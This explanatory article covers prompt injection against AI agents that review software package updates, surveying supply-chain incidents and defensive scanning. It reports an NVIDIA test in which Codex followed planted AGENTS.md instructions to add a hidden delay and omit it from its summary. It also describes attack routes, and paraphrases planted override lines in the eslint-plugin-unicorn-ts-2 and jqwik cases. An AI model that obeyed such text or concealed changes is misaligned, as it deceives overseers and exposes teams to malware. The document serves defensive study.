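# How AI agents that review software package updates can be turned against the people who rely on them

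## Package updates, AI reviewers and prompt injection

An AI package reviewer uses a large language model to read a software package, or a new version of one, and judge whether it is safe to install. Security companies run these reviewers on public package registries, and software teams run them on updates to the packages their projects use. Unusually for a security control, the reviewer mostly reads material written by the person under suspicion. A malicious author can include text that neither programmers nor computers need, in an attempt to change the model's verdict or stop the review. If the reviewer can also post comments, approve changes or run commands, the author can use the same text to try to influence those actions.

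### From the maintainer to the user's machine

A package is a unit of reusable code, published with its documentation and metadata for others to install. Its maintainer uploads each new version to a public registry, which stores and distributes packages. The registries for JavaScript and Python are npm, which GitHub owns, and PyPI, respectively. A project that needs the package lists it as a dependency in a manifest file, often with a range of acceptable versions rather than an exact one. When a developer or a build server runs the install command, the package manager fetches a version within that range, then the package's own dependencies, then theirs. Unless the project keeps a lock file that fixes the exact versions, a fresh install takes the newest release within the range.

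Projects that do fix exact versions fall behind new releases, and update bots help keep them up to date. The best known are Dependabot and Renovate. When a new version appears in the registry, the bot opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's repository with a title and a description. The change waits until someone reviews and merges it, though many teams automate the merge.

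For most of npm's history, installing a package also ran any install scripts it declared. These scripts run before, during or after installation and do legitimate chores such as compiling native code. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm would stop running a dependency's install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, a change that took effect with version 12 in July 2026. This removes the quickest way in for attackers, but a package's ordinary code still runs as soon as an application loads it. Attackers already use this route. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of logged downloads that kept its malicious loader in runtime code and needed no install script.

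On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer of axios, a very popular JavaScript library for making web requests, and published two new versions. Datadog Security Labs found that the source code of the first, 1.14.1, was identical to that of the previous version. The only meaningful change to the manifest was one added dependency, plain-crypto-js. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that this second package held the malware. Its install script ran automatically, identified the operating system, downloaded a matching backdoor, and then tried to delete itself and restore a clean manifest. Someone who read only the axios update would have seen the new dependency but not the malware.

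The malicious version was available for about three hours, and automated updates helped it spread. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that the first public repository adopted it five minutes after its release, in a commit by Dependabot, and that at least 895 public repositories did so in total. Of the 527 that GitGuardian could still examine, 214 had received the change through a pull request. Bots opened 154 of those requests, and projects merged 95 of the 154. A bot merged 50 of these without any human action.

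### Why defenders added language models

Part of the reason is the volume of malware. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* counts 7,197 malware advisories (public notices that a package is malicious) in 2025, up 69 percent from 4,268 in 2024. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) cites the security firm ReversingLabs' count of more than 10,000 malicious packages in the same year, while Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* gives a running total of 1.8 million. These totals are not comparable because the organisations count differently, but GitHub and ReversingLabs report similar rates of growth.

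Much of the 2025 increase came from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September and again in November. It searches an infected machine for credentials. If it finds an npm publishing token, it adds itself to the other packages the victim maintains and publishes new versions of them. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preparing JavaScript code for AI scanners, reports more than 1,150 packages in the first wave and 796 in the second. It also attributes most of the year's advisories to the campaign, but those two counts don't support a share that large, and GitHub names the campaign only as an example of the large campaigns behind the rise.

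The people who first wrote the worm no longer control it. Its source code became public on 12 May 2026, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks. A week later, a new wave produced 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour, more than any team of human analysts reads in that time. Another variant, ChainDrop, appeared in August. Early counts of the affected packages differed. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, gave a little over 400, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave more than three times as many.

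The number of malicious packages is a poor guide to who gets hurt. Databricks, a data and AI company, studied roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 through October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that hijacked legitimate packages made up 7 percent of them but more than 99 percent of the recorded download exposure. Attackers had created most of the others themselves, and few people downloaded those. For people who review updates, the main risk to plan for is therefore a hijacked package with a long, legitimate history. The same study found that attackers had added or changed install scripts in 78 percent of the hijacked versions. A fixed rule that checks for such changes would have flagged most of them, so fixed rules are worth keeping even if npm's new default gives attackers a reason to hide malicious code elsewhere.

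Detection rules miss some malware and often flag harmless code. The simplest rules compare dependencies with a list of known malware, so they catch a bad version only after someone has reported it. Dependabot has offered alerts of this kind for npm since March 2026 (GitHub, *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies*, 2026). Broader rules search the code for suspicious patterns. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, cite a false-positive rate of 75.5 percent for one such tool, Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor, and note that these rules easily fail when attackers disguise their code.

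Malicious code is easy to disguise. Obfuscation tools rewrite a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to read. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used an off-the-shelf tool to obfuscate a one-line program that prints a greeting, and it grew from 6 tokens to 790 (tokens are the units of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model processes). In June 2026, attackers stored their payload in the package ai-sdk-ollama as an array of more than 1.3 million integers, which the program turns back into source code and executes only when it runs. A rule that looks for password-stealing code finds none in that file. A rule could instead flag obfuscation itself, but honest companies also obfuscate their packages, for instance to protect intellectual property.

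A language model can explain what an unfamiliar function is for, which pattern matching cannot do. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zahan and others in which models beat conventional static analysis, which inspects code without running it, by 16 percent in precision (the share of flagged packages that really are malicious). The blogger jefftk (2026), in *More, and More Extensive, Supply Chain Attacks*, points out that most people never checked package updates for security problems, and that most programmers are bad at the close reading this requires, whereas models are good at it. However, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues mention a study in which models consistently labelled harmless code as malware merely because it was obfuscated. They say that in industry, models mostly complement the older methods, often as the last stage of a pipeline.

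### Reviewers that only judge and reviewers that act

The system that Nguyen and colleagues built is a verdict-only reviewer: it returns a judgement and can do nothing else. It first reduces each package to slices, the chains of statements along which data flows from a sensitive source, such as the environment variables where credentials often sit, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or sending data over the network. It then gives each slice separately to a small open model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which must reply in a fixed format with four scores between 0 and 1, one of them for malware. The package receives the highest malware score of any of its slices,

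S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ),

and counts as malicious if S is at least 0.8. On the 2,537 packages that suited this kind of analysis, the accuracy was 87 percent. Taking the maximum has a side effect that matters for security. Text that lowers the score of one slice does nothing for the others, so an attacker has to bring every incriminating slice under the threshold. Still, the worst that any text in the package can do to this model directly is to make it output wrong numbers.

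A reviewing agent can also use tools. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes one called the Dependabot Janitor, which works through the company's open Dependabot pull requests every night. An ordinary program first discards the requests that fall outside fixed limits. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude then examines the rest and can comment on, label, approve and merge them. In its first seven weeks, on some thirty repositories, the Janitor merged about 250 updates and handed more than 800 back to humans with an explanation.

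The Janitor checks whether an update will break the project and whether the project's tests would catch the breakage. It does not look for malware, which those tests can miss. The compromised axios 1.14.1 contained the same axios code as its predecessor, so a project's tests could have passed as before. But the Janitor has permissions that a malware-hunting agent might also have, and it reads changelogs from the same outside authors. Similar arrangements are spreading. GitHub now lets teams assign Dependabot alerts to coding agents, which can rewrite a project's code to fit an update or replace a compromised version with an earlier one, according to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026). GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the platform involve an agent, a figure that is not limited to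 package updates.

### What prompt injection is and why it works

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model processes, which the model then treats as an instruction. Security writers call it indirect when the attacker plants the text where the model will read it instead of sending it to the model directly. Prompt injection through packages is normally indirect.

The cause is how a model receives its input. Suppose an operator writes instructions asking for a malware verdict, and the reviewing software appends a suspect file. A tokenizer converts the whole text into one sequence of tokens, each represented by an integer. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe how the operator's instructions, any earlier conversation and the source code must share the same context window, the limited number of tokens a model can take in at once. The model computes its reply from everything in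 that sequence, so a sentence in the file phrased as an instruction enters the computation in the same way as a sentence from the operator.

Web applications once had a similar weakness. They pasted what a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of command language could change what the database did. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command. A language model has no such separate channels. Developers approximate them by inserting special marker tokens around the operator's text and training the model to give that text priority. Models trained this way disregard many planted instructions, but the priority is a learned tendency that other features of the input can outweigh, and no separate mechanism checks who wrote a sentence before that sentence affects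 the answer.

Code review makes the separation harder still. The reviewer can't ignore suspect text, because its job is to work out what that text means and does. Packages are also full of legitimate instructions, such as installation steps in the documentation and notes that programmers leave for one another. An attacker can easily add more. A computer discards the comments when it runs a JavaScript file, so a comment aimed at the model doesn't affect how the malware works. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues therefore assume in their threat model that an attacker may use prompt-like content, obfuscation and sheer bulk to influence the verdict.

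Gen Agent Trust Hub's *dependabot-pr-automation* (2026) is a security audit of a published add-on that lets an agent handle Dependabot pull requests. The auditors found that the agent reads pull request titles, labels and file lists, and can approve and merge pull requests. They also found that the add-on defines no delimiters or warnings to keep the agent from following instructions embedded in what it reads. They called the add-on susceptible to indirect prompt injection but gave it an overall pass.

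### The argument in three premises

The argument that an attacker can use an AI reviewer rests on three premises. One is that the reviewer must read what the attacker wrote. Defenders can reduce this exposure. Slicing cut the average input by 99.75 percent in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, and the CASHEWS tool shortens long names and strings because an attacker can choose them freely. But defenders cannot eliminate the exposure, because the reviewer must still judge the attacker's remaining code. Other text that reaches the reviewer, such as a pull request description, adds to the exposure.

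The next premise is that the model cannot reliably separate the material under review from its instructions. A model may resist nearly every attempt, and better training may raise that proportion, but an attacker who can obtain the same model or a similar one can try many wordings in private and publish only the one that worked. A low average failure rate is therefore less reassuring against attackers than it would be against accidents.

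The last premise is that people or other programs act on the reviewer's verdict, or that the reviewer acts itself. A reviewer that only gives verdicts has no permissions, but if updates are merged automatically after a clean verdict, whoever controls the verdict in effect decides what gets merged.

Together, the premises give a package's author some influence over whatever the review can trigger. AI review can still be better than no review, provided the team doesn't drop its other checks because of it. No human read the 50 axios updates that bots both opened and merged before they went in, and a reviewer that an occasional attacker can fool would still stop others. The case for a reviewing agent is weaker. An attacker who fools a reviewer that only gives a verdict gets a bad package past one check, but one who steers an agent may also gain the use of credentials and tools that package authors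 could not have reached without the agent.

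## Tracing how an update's text reaches the reviewer and what it can cause

Suppose a team's web application depends on shortdate, an invented JavaScript library that formats dates. An attacker steals the maintainer's npm login and publishes version 2.4.1, which formats dates as before but also collects credentials from any machine that loads it. The team uses Renovate to propose updates and a reviewing agent to check them. The agent can read the pull request, download the package, run commands in a copy of the project and post comments. The attacker has no access to the team's systems but can write or choose much of the text the agent will read.

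### Where the attacker's words enter

The package metadata takes effect before the review starts. Whoever publishes the version fills it in, including a description, keywords and the address of the source repository. According to Renovate's documentation, the bot takes the source address from the registry's response, looks in that repository for releases and changelog files, and copies the entries for the relevant versions into the body of the pull request. The metadata therefore helps determine whose release notes the team sees. An attacker who has only the npm login, and can't edit the real shortdate repository, could give the address of another repository and write the notes there.

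The release notes reach the reviewer inside a pull request that the team's own bot opened, so they can look more official than they are. Dependabot's security updates also include release notes, changelog entries and commit details, according to GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests*. Commit messages often come from outside contributors, so someone with no publishing rights may get a sentence into the pull request.

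The agent then downloads the package and reads the README, the introductory document that most packages include. This is reasonable, because whether code is suspicious depends partly on what the library is supposed to do. The attacker can use the README to present the credential collection as an ordinary feature.

An attacker can also put text for the reviewer in the code itself. The team could strip comments before the review, but strings, the pieces of text that a program handles as data, are harder to remove. An error message is a string, but so are the web address that receives the stolen credentials and the command that collects them, so a filter that deleted strings would also delete evidence of the attack.

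Variable and function names can mislead a model without containing any instruction. For example, a function that steals credentials can have a harmless name. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 turning obfuscated code back into readable code, plausible but wrong names survived into the readable version, so anyone who reads it later sees them too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names can confuse both people and models, and can lead models to give wrong answers with high confidence. Models tuned for reasoning were more robust.

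Instruction files such as AGENTS.md tell AI agents how to work on a project, including which coding conventions to follow. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, loads these files before it begins any work and applies them for the whole session. A reviewing agent should treat an AGENTS.md inside the shortdate package as one more file to examine. But if the agent uses the unpacked package as its working folder, it may load the file as trusted instructions instead.

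Some configuration files are even more dangerous because they run commands without needing a model to follow instructions. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) describes how the Miasma worm used seven such files, for tools including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the VS Code editor, to start the same malicious program. Some of these files run their commands when a developer opens the folder or starts an agent session, usually after a single trust prompt. A reviewer that opened a suspect repository in one of these tools could run the malware before reading any of it.

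The last entry point is the output of commands the agent runs. "npm view" prints the registry's metadata for a package, and a test run prints whatever the package's code writes to the screen. The code can assemble that text as it runs, so the agent may read sentences that aren't in any of the files it opened. Snyk's *dependabot-review* (2026), a security audit of a published add-on for reviewing Dependabot updates, found that the add-on requires the agent to fetch release notes, changelogs, "npm view" output and code changes, and to decide from them whether to merge. Snyk rated the risk of indirect prompt injection as medium.

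### Five outcomes and what each requires

Lynch (2025) writes in *From Prompts to Pwns* that an attack on an AI system requires a way for the attacker's data to reach the model and a downstream effect for that data to trigger. All eight entry points can get the data to the model. The effects it can trigger depend on the reviewer's permissions and the software around the reviewer.

A false clearance is a verdict of "safe" on a malicious update. For a false clearance of shortdate 2.4.1 to cause harm, the model has to give the attacker's text more weight than the credential-collecting code, and a person or program has to act on the verdict. Taking away the reviewer's power to merge doesn't prevent a false clearance, because the model can still give the wrong advice. *GitInject* (2026) tested prompt injection against AI tools in live GitHub workflows and concluded that advisory-only permissions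 stop the AI from merging by itself but do not restore the integrity of the review.

The attacker may also try to prevent the review from reaching a verdict, for instance with text that exceeds the model's context window or triggers a refusal. The effect depends on how the team chose to handle missing verdicts, perhaps without much thought. If the pipeline treats a missing verdict as a pass, the update goes through just as it would after a false clearance, and the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. If the pipeline holds the update, the attacker only causes a delay.

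A false alarm blocks a good update. Suppose the real maintainer regains control and publishes shortdate 2.4.2, which removes the malware. The attacker benefits if reviewers reject it, because the teams relying on those reviewers then stay on 2.4.1. The attacker would have to get text into an update that someone else publishes, perhaps through a harmless-looking contribution that the maintainer accepts. False alarms can also happen without an attacker. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub and found that its most common use was by projects directing their own agents. A reviewer that treated all such text as proof of an attack would block honest packages.

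The model's output can lead to an action with the reviewer's permissions only if something, usually a tool, acts on that output. NVIDIA points out that when a model's output controls which commands run, an attacker who can influence the output may be able to run commands. If the agent's environment also holds secrets, the attacker may be able to steal them, as Microsoft (2026) showed for an agent that runs in GitHub workflows.

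An update's text can also cause harm through the reviewer's comments, a less obvious route than its tools. On the code-hosting platform GitLab, a comment can contain a command, called a quick action, which GitLab carries out with the commenter's rights. Kudelski Security found that prompt injection could make PR-Agent, an AI code reviewer, post comments containing such commands, including one that approves the proposed change. Whether it is safe to let an agent comment therefore depends on what other software does with the comments, which the designers may not have considered.

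A misleading summary is a description of the update that leaves out or misstates something important. It can do harm only if the reviewer writes free text and a reader relies on that text instead of checking the code. The reader may be the person who approves the update or another agent. If it is another agent, the summary can also pass the attacker's instructions on to it. A summary can mislead even when the verdict is right. If the reviewer flags shortdate 2.4.1 but describes the problem as a formatting error, the person approving the update may well overrule the reviewer.

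The table pairs each entry point with each outcome. Its entries follow from the requirements above and are not measured success rates. "Any" means any AI reviewer that reads the text, "agent" means only a reviewing agent, and "prose" means only a reviewer that writes an explanation along with its verdict.

| Entry point | False clearance | No verdict | False alarm | Action with permissions | Misleading summary |
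|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package metadata | any | any | any | agent | prose |
| Release notes in the pull request | any | any | any | agent | prose |
| README | any | any | any | agent | prose |
| Code comments | any | any | any | agent | prose |
| String values | any | any | any | agent | prose |
| Variable and function names | any | any | any | unlikely | prose |
| Instruction files | any | any | any | agent | prose |
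| Output of commands | agent | agent | agent | agent | agent |
| **Verdict-only reviewer** | possible | possible | possible | not possible | only with prose |

Limiting what the reviewer can do rules out more outcomes than closing one entry point. Stripping comments, for example, closes one entry point but leaves every outcome possible through the others. Removing the reviewer's tools prevents actions with its permissions, however the text reaches it, and also closes the entry point that depends on running commands. Restricting the reply to fixed fields rules out misleading summaries as well. The reviewer that Nguyen and colleagues built has both restrictions, with no tools and a reply of only four scores.

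Both exclusions depend on the surrounding program. If that program runs "npm view" itself and pastes the result into the prompt, command output can reach a verdict-only reviewer. If it posts the model's explanation unchecked as a GitLab comment, a reviewer with no tools could trigger a quick action. A team should therefore examine the whole pipeline before calling a reviewer verdict-only.

### NVIDIA's instruction-file demonstration

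A test by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, shows how an instruction file and a misleading summary can work together. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which Vaughan dates to 20 April 2026, describes a small program in Go that printed a greeting and depended on a library the team had made malicious. The team asked Codex to change the greeting.

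The library first checked for an environment variable that marks a Codex environment, and on an ordinary developer's machine it did nothing unusual. Inside Codex, it ran code during the build that wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the start of the program, leave the delay out of every summary and commit message, ignore the user's request, and add a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay. Codex followed these instructions. The modified program in NVIDIA's post contains the delay and the comment, and still prints the old greeting. The pull request summary did not mention the delay.

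NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attack only works if malicious code is already running in the build. The attacker still gained something, because the project's own agent added the delay to the project's source code, where it would have stayed after the team removed the bad library. However, a person who read the code change would have seen the delay. NVIDIA demonstrated only one scenario and gave no success rate.

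Attacking a reviewer is different from attacking Codex, which was writing code and had no reason to suspect the library. A reviewer's task is to look for signs of malice. The library could also run code and put its file where Codex expected trusted instructions. shortdate can't do this if the reviewer reads the package without running it and doesn't load the package's files as its own configuration. The code comment is a closer match for an attack on a reviewer, because the model that summarised the pull request only had to read the changed code. A sentence in that code was apparently enough to keep the most important change out of the summary. An attacker could put a sentence like that in any package without first running any code.

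### Two precedents without language models

Antivirus software has long had to read hostile files while running with high privileges. In *0wning Antivirus*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Wheeler and Mehta (2005) observed that a scanner is useful only if outside input can reach it. They presented exploitable flaws in products from Symantec, McAfee, Trend Micro and F-Secure. The last three did not properly check the length of a file name inside a compressed archive, so an overlong name overwrote memory next to the space reserved for it. In Trend Micro's product, that memory belonged to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can do anything on the machine.

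Such flaws were common. In *Attacking Antivirus*, Xue (2008) counted 165 reported vulnerabilities in antivirus software over four years, with the annual count rising from 9 in 2004 to 60 in 2007. Xue partly blamed the hundreds of file formats, many of them complex, that a scanner has to process, and noted that most of the flaws were in the code that decompresses files. In *Sophail*, Ormandy describes an example in Sophos's software, which reserved 32,768 bytes for each block of a certain archive format. The format allows a block to declare a size of up to 65,535 bytes, and some parts of the program never checked whether the declared size fit in the reserved space.

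Ormandy (2016) later found that Symantec unpacked compressed programs inside the Windows kernel. Because the product examined every file passing through the system, an attacker only had to email the victim a malicious file, which the victim did not need to open. Ormandy called antivirus "a significant tradeoff in terms of increasing attack surface", meaning that it gives attackers more ways in. Computerworld also reports his finding that outsiders could generate Sophos's virus signatures themselves, which would let them flood users with false positives.

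Attackers still target antivirus programs. *Microsoft Defender Flaws Exploited on Windows, Two Left Unpatched* (Johnivan, 2026) reports that attackers were using three flaws in Microsoft's built-in antivirus in April 2026, two of which could give them full control of the system. Microsoft fixed the two that were still unpatched in May. *Microsoft Patches Exploited UnDefend and RedSun Defender Zero-Days* (OffSeq, 2026) describes one of these as a denial of service. This resembles the "no verdict" outcome because the attacker stops the protection from working without needing to deceive it.

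The compromise of Trivy in March 2026 exposed a different weakness. Trivy is a widely used open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it automatically through a GitHub Action, a reusable step in a workflow. Workflows usually refer to an action by a version tag, a label that its owner can move to different code. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers obtained an access token in late February through a misconfigured workflow. The team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to move 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main action to malicious code.

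Projects that used those tags ran the new code without changing anything. The code collected passwords, tokens and keys, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. Based on the times Aqua Security reported, workflows that used the action were exposed for about twelve hours. OSV's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), lists the incident's severity as 9.4 out of 10. Crosley's *The Supply Chain Is the Attack Surface* describes how the attackers also stole a PyPI publishing token from LiteLLM, a library for connecting software to AI models. LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy as a security check. Five days after the Trivy compromise, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which users downloaded almost 47,000 times in 46 minutes.

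The Trivy attackers replaced the scanner itself, so they didn't need to fool it with a hostile file. An AI reviewer is exposed to the same kind of attack because it is also software with dependencies, release credentials and often access to secrets. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not protect a team whose reviewer had itself installed a malicious update.

### What changes when the weak point is plain language

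The antivirus flaws were programming errors that the vendors could correct. Once Sophos compares the declared size of a block with the space available, that attack stops working for good. Developers can't block the README of shortdate 2.4.1 with a similar check, because it breaks no rule of its format and the reviewer has to read it. In an article on similar attacks against coding agents, Tenki quotes the security researcher Aonan Guan, who says the injected text is "not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process".

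Injected text is easier to write than an antivirus exploit but less dependable. Ormandy had to work out how Symantec's program handled memory and then build a file malformed in a precise way, but one of his exploits worked every time against the default configuration. Someone without those skills can write a sentence addressed to a reviewer. Whether it works may depend on the model, the operator's instructions and chance, so a team that tests one injection and sees it fail has learned little about whether the next one will work.

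The possible damage also differs. A successful attack on Symantec's scanner let the attacker run any code with the highest privileges on the machine. Injected text can only make the model produce output, and the surrounding software determines what that output can do. A team can therefore limit the harm in advance, without knowing what wording an attacker will use. Ormandy similarly recommended running the risky parts of antivirus engines in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few privileges. This is still good advice for a reviewing agent, but a sandbox protects only the machine, not the agent's judgement. A sandboxed reviewer can still call shortdate 2.4.1 safe, and the sandbox will let that answer through because the reviewer has to be able to report its conclusion.

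## Searching a package for text addressed to an AI

A library that formats dates has no reason to contain a sentence meant for an AI system. A team can therefore search each update for such text. If shortdate 2.4.1 contains any, the team can treat it as evidence against the package and whoever published that version, even if the model calls the code safe. An ordinary program should do the search before the model reads anything, because such a program only compares text with rules and can't follow instructions it finds.

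### eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2

In February 2024 an npm user called hamburgerisland uploaded a package whose name imitated eslint-plugin-unicorn, a popular add-on for the JavaScript code checker ESLint. The security company Koi found that the uploader had copied the real add-on's README but none of its checking rules. From version 1.1.3 onwards, an install script in the package collected all the environment variables it could read, including any passwords and access tokens stored in them, and sent them to an address at Pipedream, a legitimate automation service whose traffic blends in with that of other developer tools.

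Koi's scanner flagged version 1.2.1 in late 2025 because of a line that stored text in a variable called "prompt". The text was a request to forget all prior knowledge, followed by an assurance that the code was legitimate and tested in an internal sandbox. Nothing else in the package used the variable, so the text had no effect on how the malware ran. Koi had trained its scanner to recognise attempts to manipulate AI security tools, and the find led its researchers to look into the package's history.

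OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024) records that an automated project, OpenSSF Package Analysis, had already identified an earlier version, 1.1.6, as malicious on 20 February 2024 because it communicated with a suspicious domain. That finding covered only the one version, npm left the package in place, and the uploader kept publishing. When The Hacker News covered the case, the package was still available and had been downloaded 18,988 times. OSV extended its record to all versions on 2 December 2025. Snyk's *eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2@0.0.1-security vulnerabilities* shows that npm has since replaced the package with a placeholder.

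Koi says it does not know whether the technique has fooled any security tool. The package's survival for more than 21 months doesn't show that the planted text worked. A simpler explanation is that the databases listed only one version and npm removed none. The only documented effect of the text was to draw attention to a version that the databases had missed, which worked against the attacker.

### Amazon's warning and a package made only of instructions

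In mid-2026, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* described attackers as beginning to probe AI-based code systems: "They're writing malware for AI reviewers to approve." It lists source comments, README files, code documentation and test data as places where attackers can hide instructions. They might use these instructions to get malicious code marked as safe, have one file skipped, or trigger some other action during the analysis.

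The report is weaker evidence than that sentence suggests. Amazon expects prompt injection to become more common in malicious packages, but it names no package that contained such text and no scanner that was misled by it. Most of the report is about the North Korean group that Amazon links to the axios compromise and, with medium confidence, to three others. Amazon does not say that the group used prompt injection in any of the four.

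Amazon had an example from the previous month, though it targeted a different kind of AI system. OSV's *MAL-2026-5807* (2026) includes findings from Amazon Inspector, the company's vulnerability scanner, on an npm package called sam-package. According to Amazon, the only purpose of version 1.2.1 was to inject instructions into AI coding assistants. The package's author put the instructions in an error message, the README and the type definitions, a file that code editors read to offer suggestions. An assistant that followed them would have added code to the user's web application that ran in every visitor's browser and sent configuration data and environment variables to an outside address.

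The text was the main reason for classifying that version as malware. It is less clear whether sam-package was a serious attack. The package was labeled as a test, and one of the destinations was "attacker.com", which looks like a placeholder. Amazon took both details as confirming malicious intent, but they would also fit an experiment. The difference hardly matters to a team deciding whether to install it.

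### jqwik and the maintainer who objected to AI

The text can also come from a package's rightful owner. On 25 May 2026 Johannes Link, the maintainer of the Java testing library jqwik, published version 1.10.0 to Maven Central, the main registry for Java. Whenever a project ran its tests, the new version printed an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code, followed by control codes that erase the current line on a terminal. A developer watching the tests would not see the instruction, but it would still appear in full in the raw output captured by a build log or a coding agent.

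Link made little effort to hide the change in the source. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that the function was named for what it does, which is print a message for coding agents. It also reports that Link regards generative AI as unethical and called the line "openly communicated resistance". A user noticed the line in a Dependabot update two days after the release and decompiled the package to find where it came from. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that the release notes did not mention the hidden behaviour at first, and that Link added a mention after complaints.

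The known damage is small. Snyk cites one documented encounter, in which Claude Code flagged the instruction on the first test run, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. An agent that followed the instruction and had permission to change files could have deleted the project's tests. Version 1.10.1 replaced the instruction with a milder one, telling agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and made the erasing optional. Even the milder version could affect an agent like the Dependabot Janitor, which relies on test results when deciding whether to merge an update.

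Existing checks were unlikely to catch the text added to jqwik. *protestware for coding agents* explains that scanners look for things like install scripts, network calls and disguised code, but jqwik had added a print statement with 68 bytes of plain text. Its provenance, the signed record of where and how a version was built, didn't help either, because the legitimate maintainer had released the change through the normal process. Snyk notes that the security community hasn't settled whether deliberate text of this kind is a vulnerability. A search for text addressed to an AI would only have to stop the update until someone had read the text, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability.

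### How a search works

The simplest search checks a package's text against a list of patterns. Syed Anas Mohiuddin's pkg-inject, a scanner for npm and PyPI packages, has ten. PyPI's *pkg-inject* page describes patterns for text that addresses an AI assistant by name, tries to cancel earlier instructions, gives the model a new role, applies only if the reader is an AI, or asks for credentials. Another pattern covers instructions inside HTML comments, which are hidden when a website displays the README but remain in the file. Each pattern has a severity score, and a team can set its build to fail when a match reaches a chosen score.

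pkg-inject is built to protect coding assistants, so a team that wants to protect a reviewer would have to extend it. Its release record, *pkg-inject* (2026), gives its scope as package metadata and documentation. The text in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 was in the code, where a search with that scope would not have looked. The example commands for automated builds also pass the scanner package names without version numbers. A reviewer has to know that the search covered the exact version in the pull request, in the form in which the registry distributes it. The jqwik user found the sentence in the compiled package, and a search of the public repository alone would miss text that an attacker had added just before publishing.

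A pattern search can miss text that contains invisible or lookalike characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some that are invisible. One group, the tag characters, can spell out a sentence that a person can't see but a model may be able to read. Zero-width characters can break up a word so that it no longer matches a pattern, and a Cyrillic letter can replace a Latin one that looks the same. PyPI's *ctxsentry* page describes a scanner that decodes tag characters and displays the hidden text, removes zero-width characters, replaces lookalike letters with the usual ones, and then applies its rules again. The scanner also decodes text stored in common encodings such as base64 and searches the result.

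Hidden characters are stronger evidence of an attack than a visible sentence addressed to an AI, because few honest authors need to hide English text in a package such as a date library. They aren't proof, since some emoji and some writing systems, such as Persian, normally use zero-width characters. A rule that flags every zero-width character could flag a harmless file of translations.

A small classifier can replace or supplement the list. This model is trained on examples of injected and ordinary text, and it scores each new passage. It can recognise wordings that are not on the list. Koi's scanner is a trained detector of this general kind, although Koi gives no error rates for it.

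The last method is to compare the update with an earlier version and examine only the new text. Antunovic's *The Maintainer Trap* proposes flagging a release that adds natural-language sentences to source files, particularly if they are commands aimed at an AI or don't fit the library's purpose. This suits hijacked packages, which usually have many legitimate earlier versions to compare with. It would have been less useful against eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, which was fraudulent from early on.

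The comparison should start from the version the project is running. Amazon describes attackers who behave like real maintainers for weeks or months before they publish anything harmful. Such an attacker could add a sentence addressed to an AI in shortdate 2.4.0 and the malware in 2.4.1. A team moving straight from 2.3 to 2.4.1 would miss the sentence if it compared only the last two releases.

### False alarms

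Plenty of honest packages contain text addressed to an AI. A library for building chatbots ships with prompts that tell a model what role to play, and its test data may include hostile prompts to check that the chatbot resists them. Security tools are the most awkward case, because a scanner for prompt injection has to contain descriptions of the attacks it looks for. The pkg-inject README quotes several sample attacks, including one inside an HTML comment, and should trigger the tool's own rules. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found that ordinary projects also hide instructions for their own coding agents.

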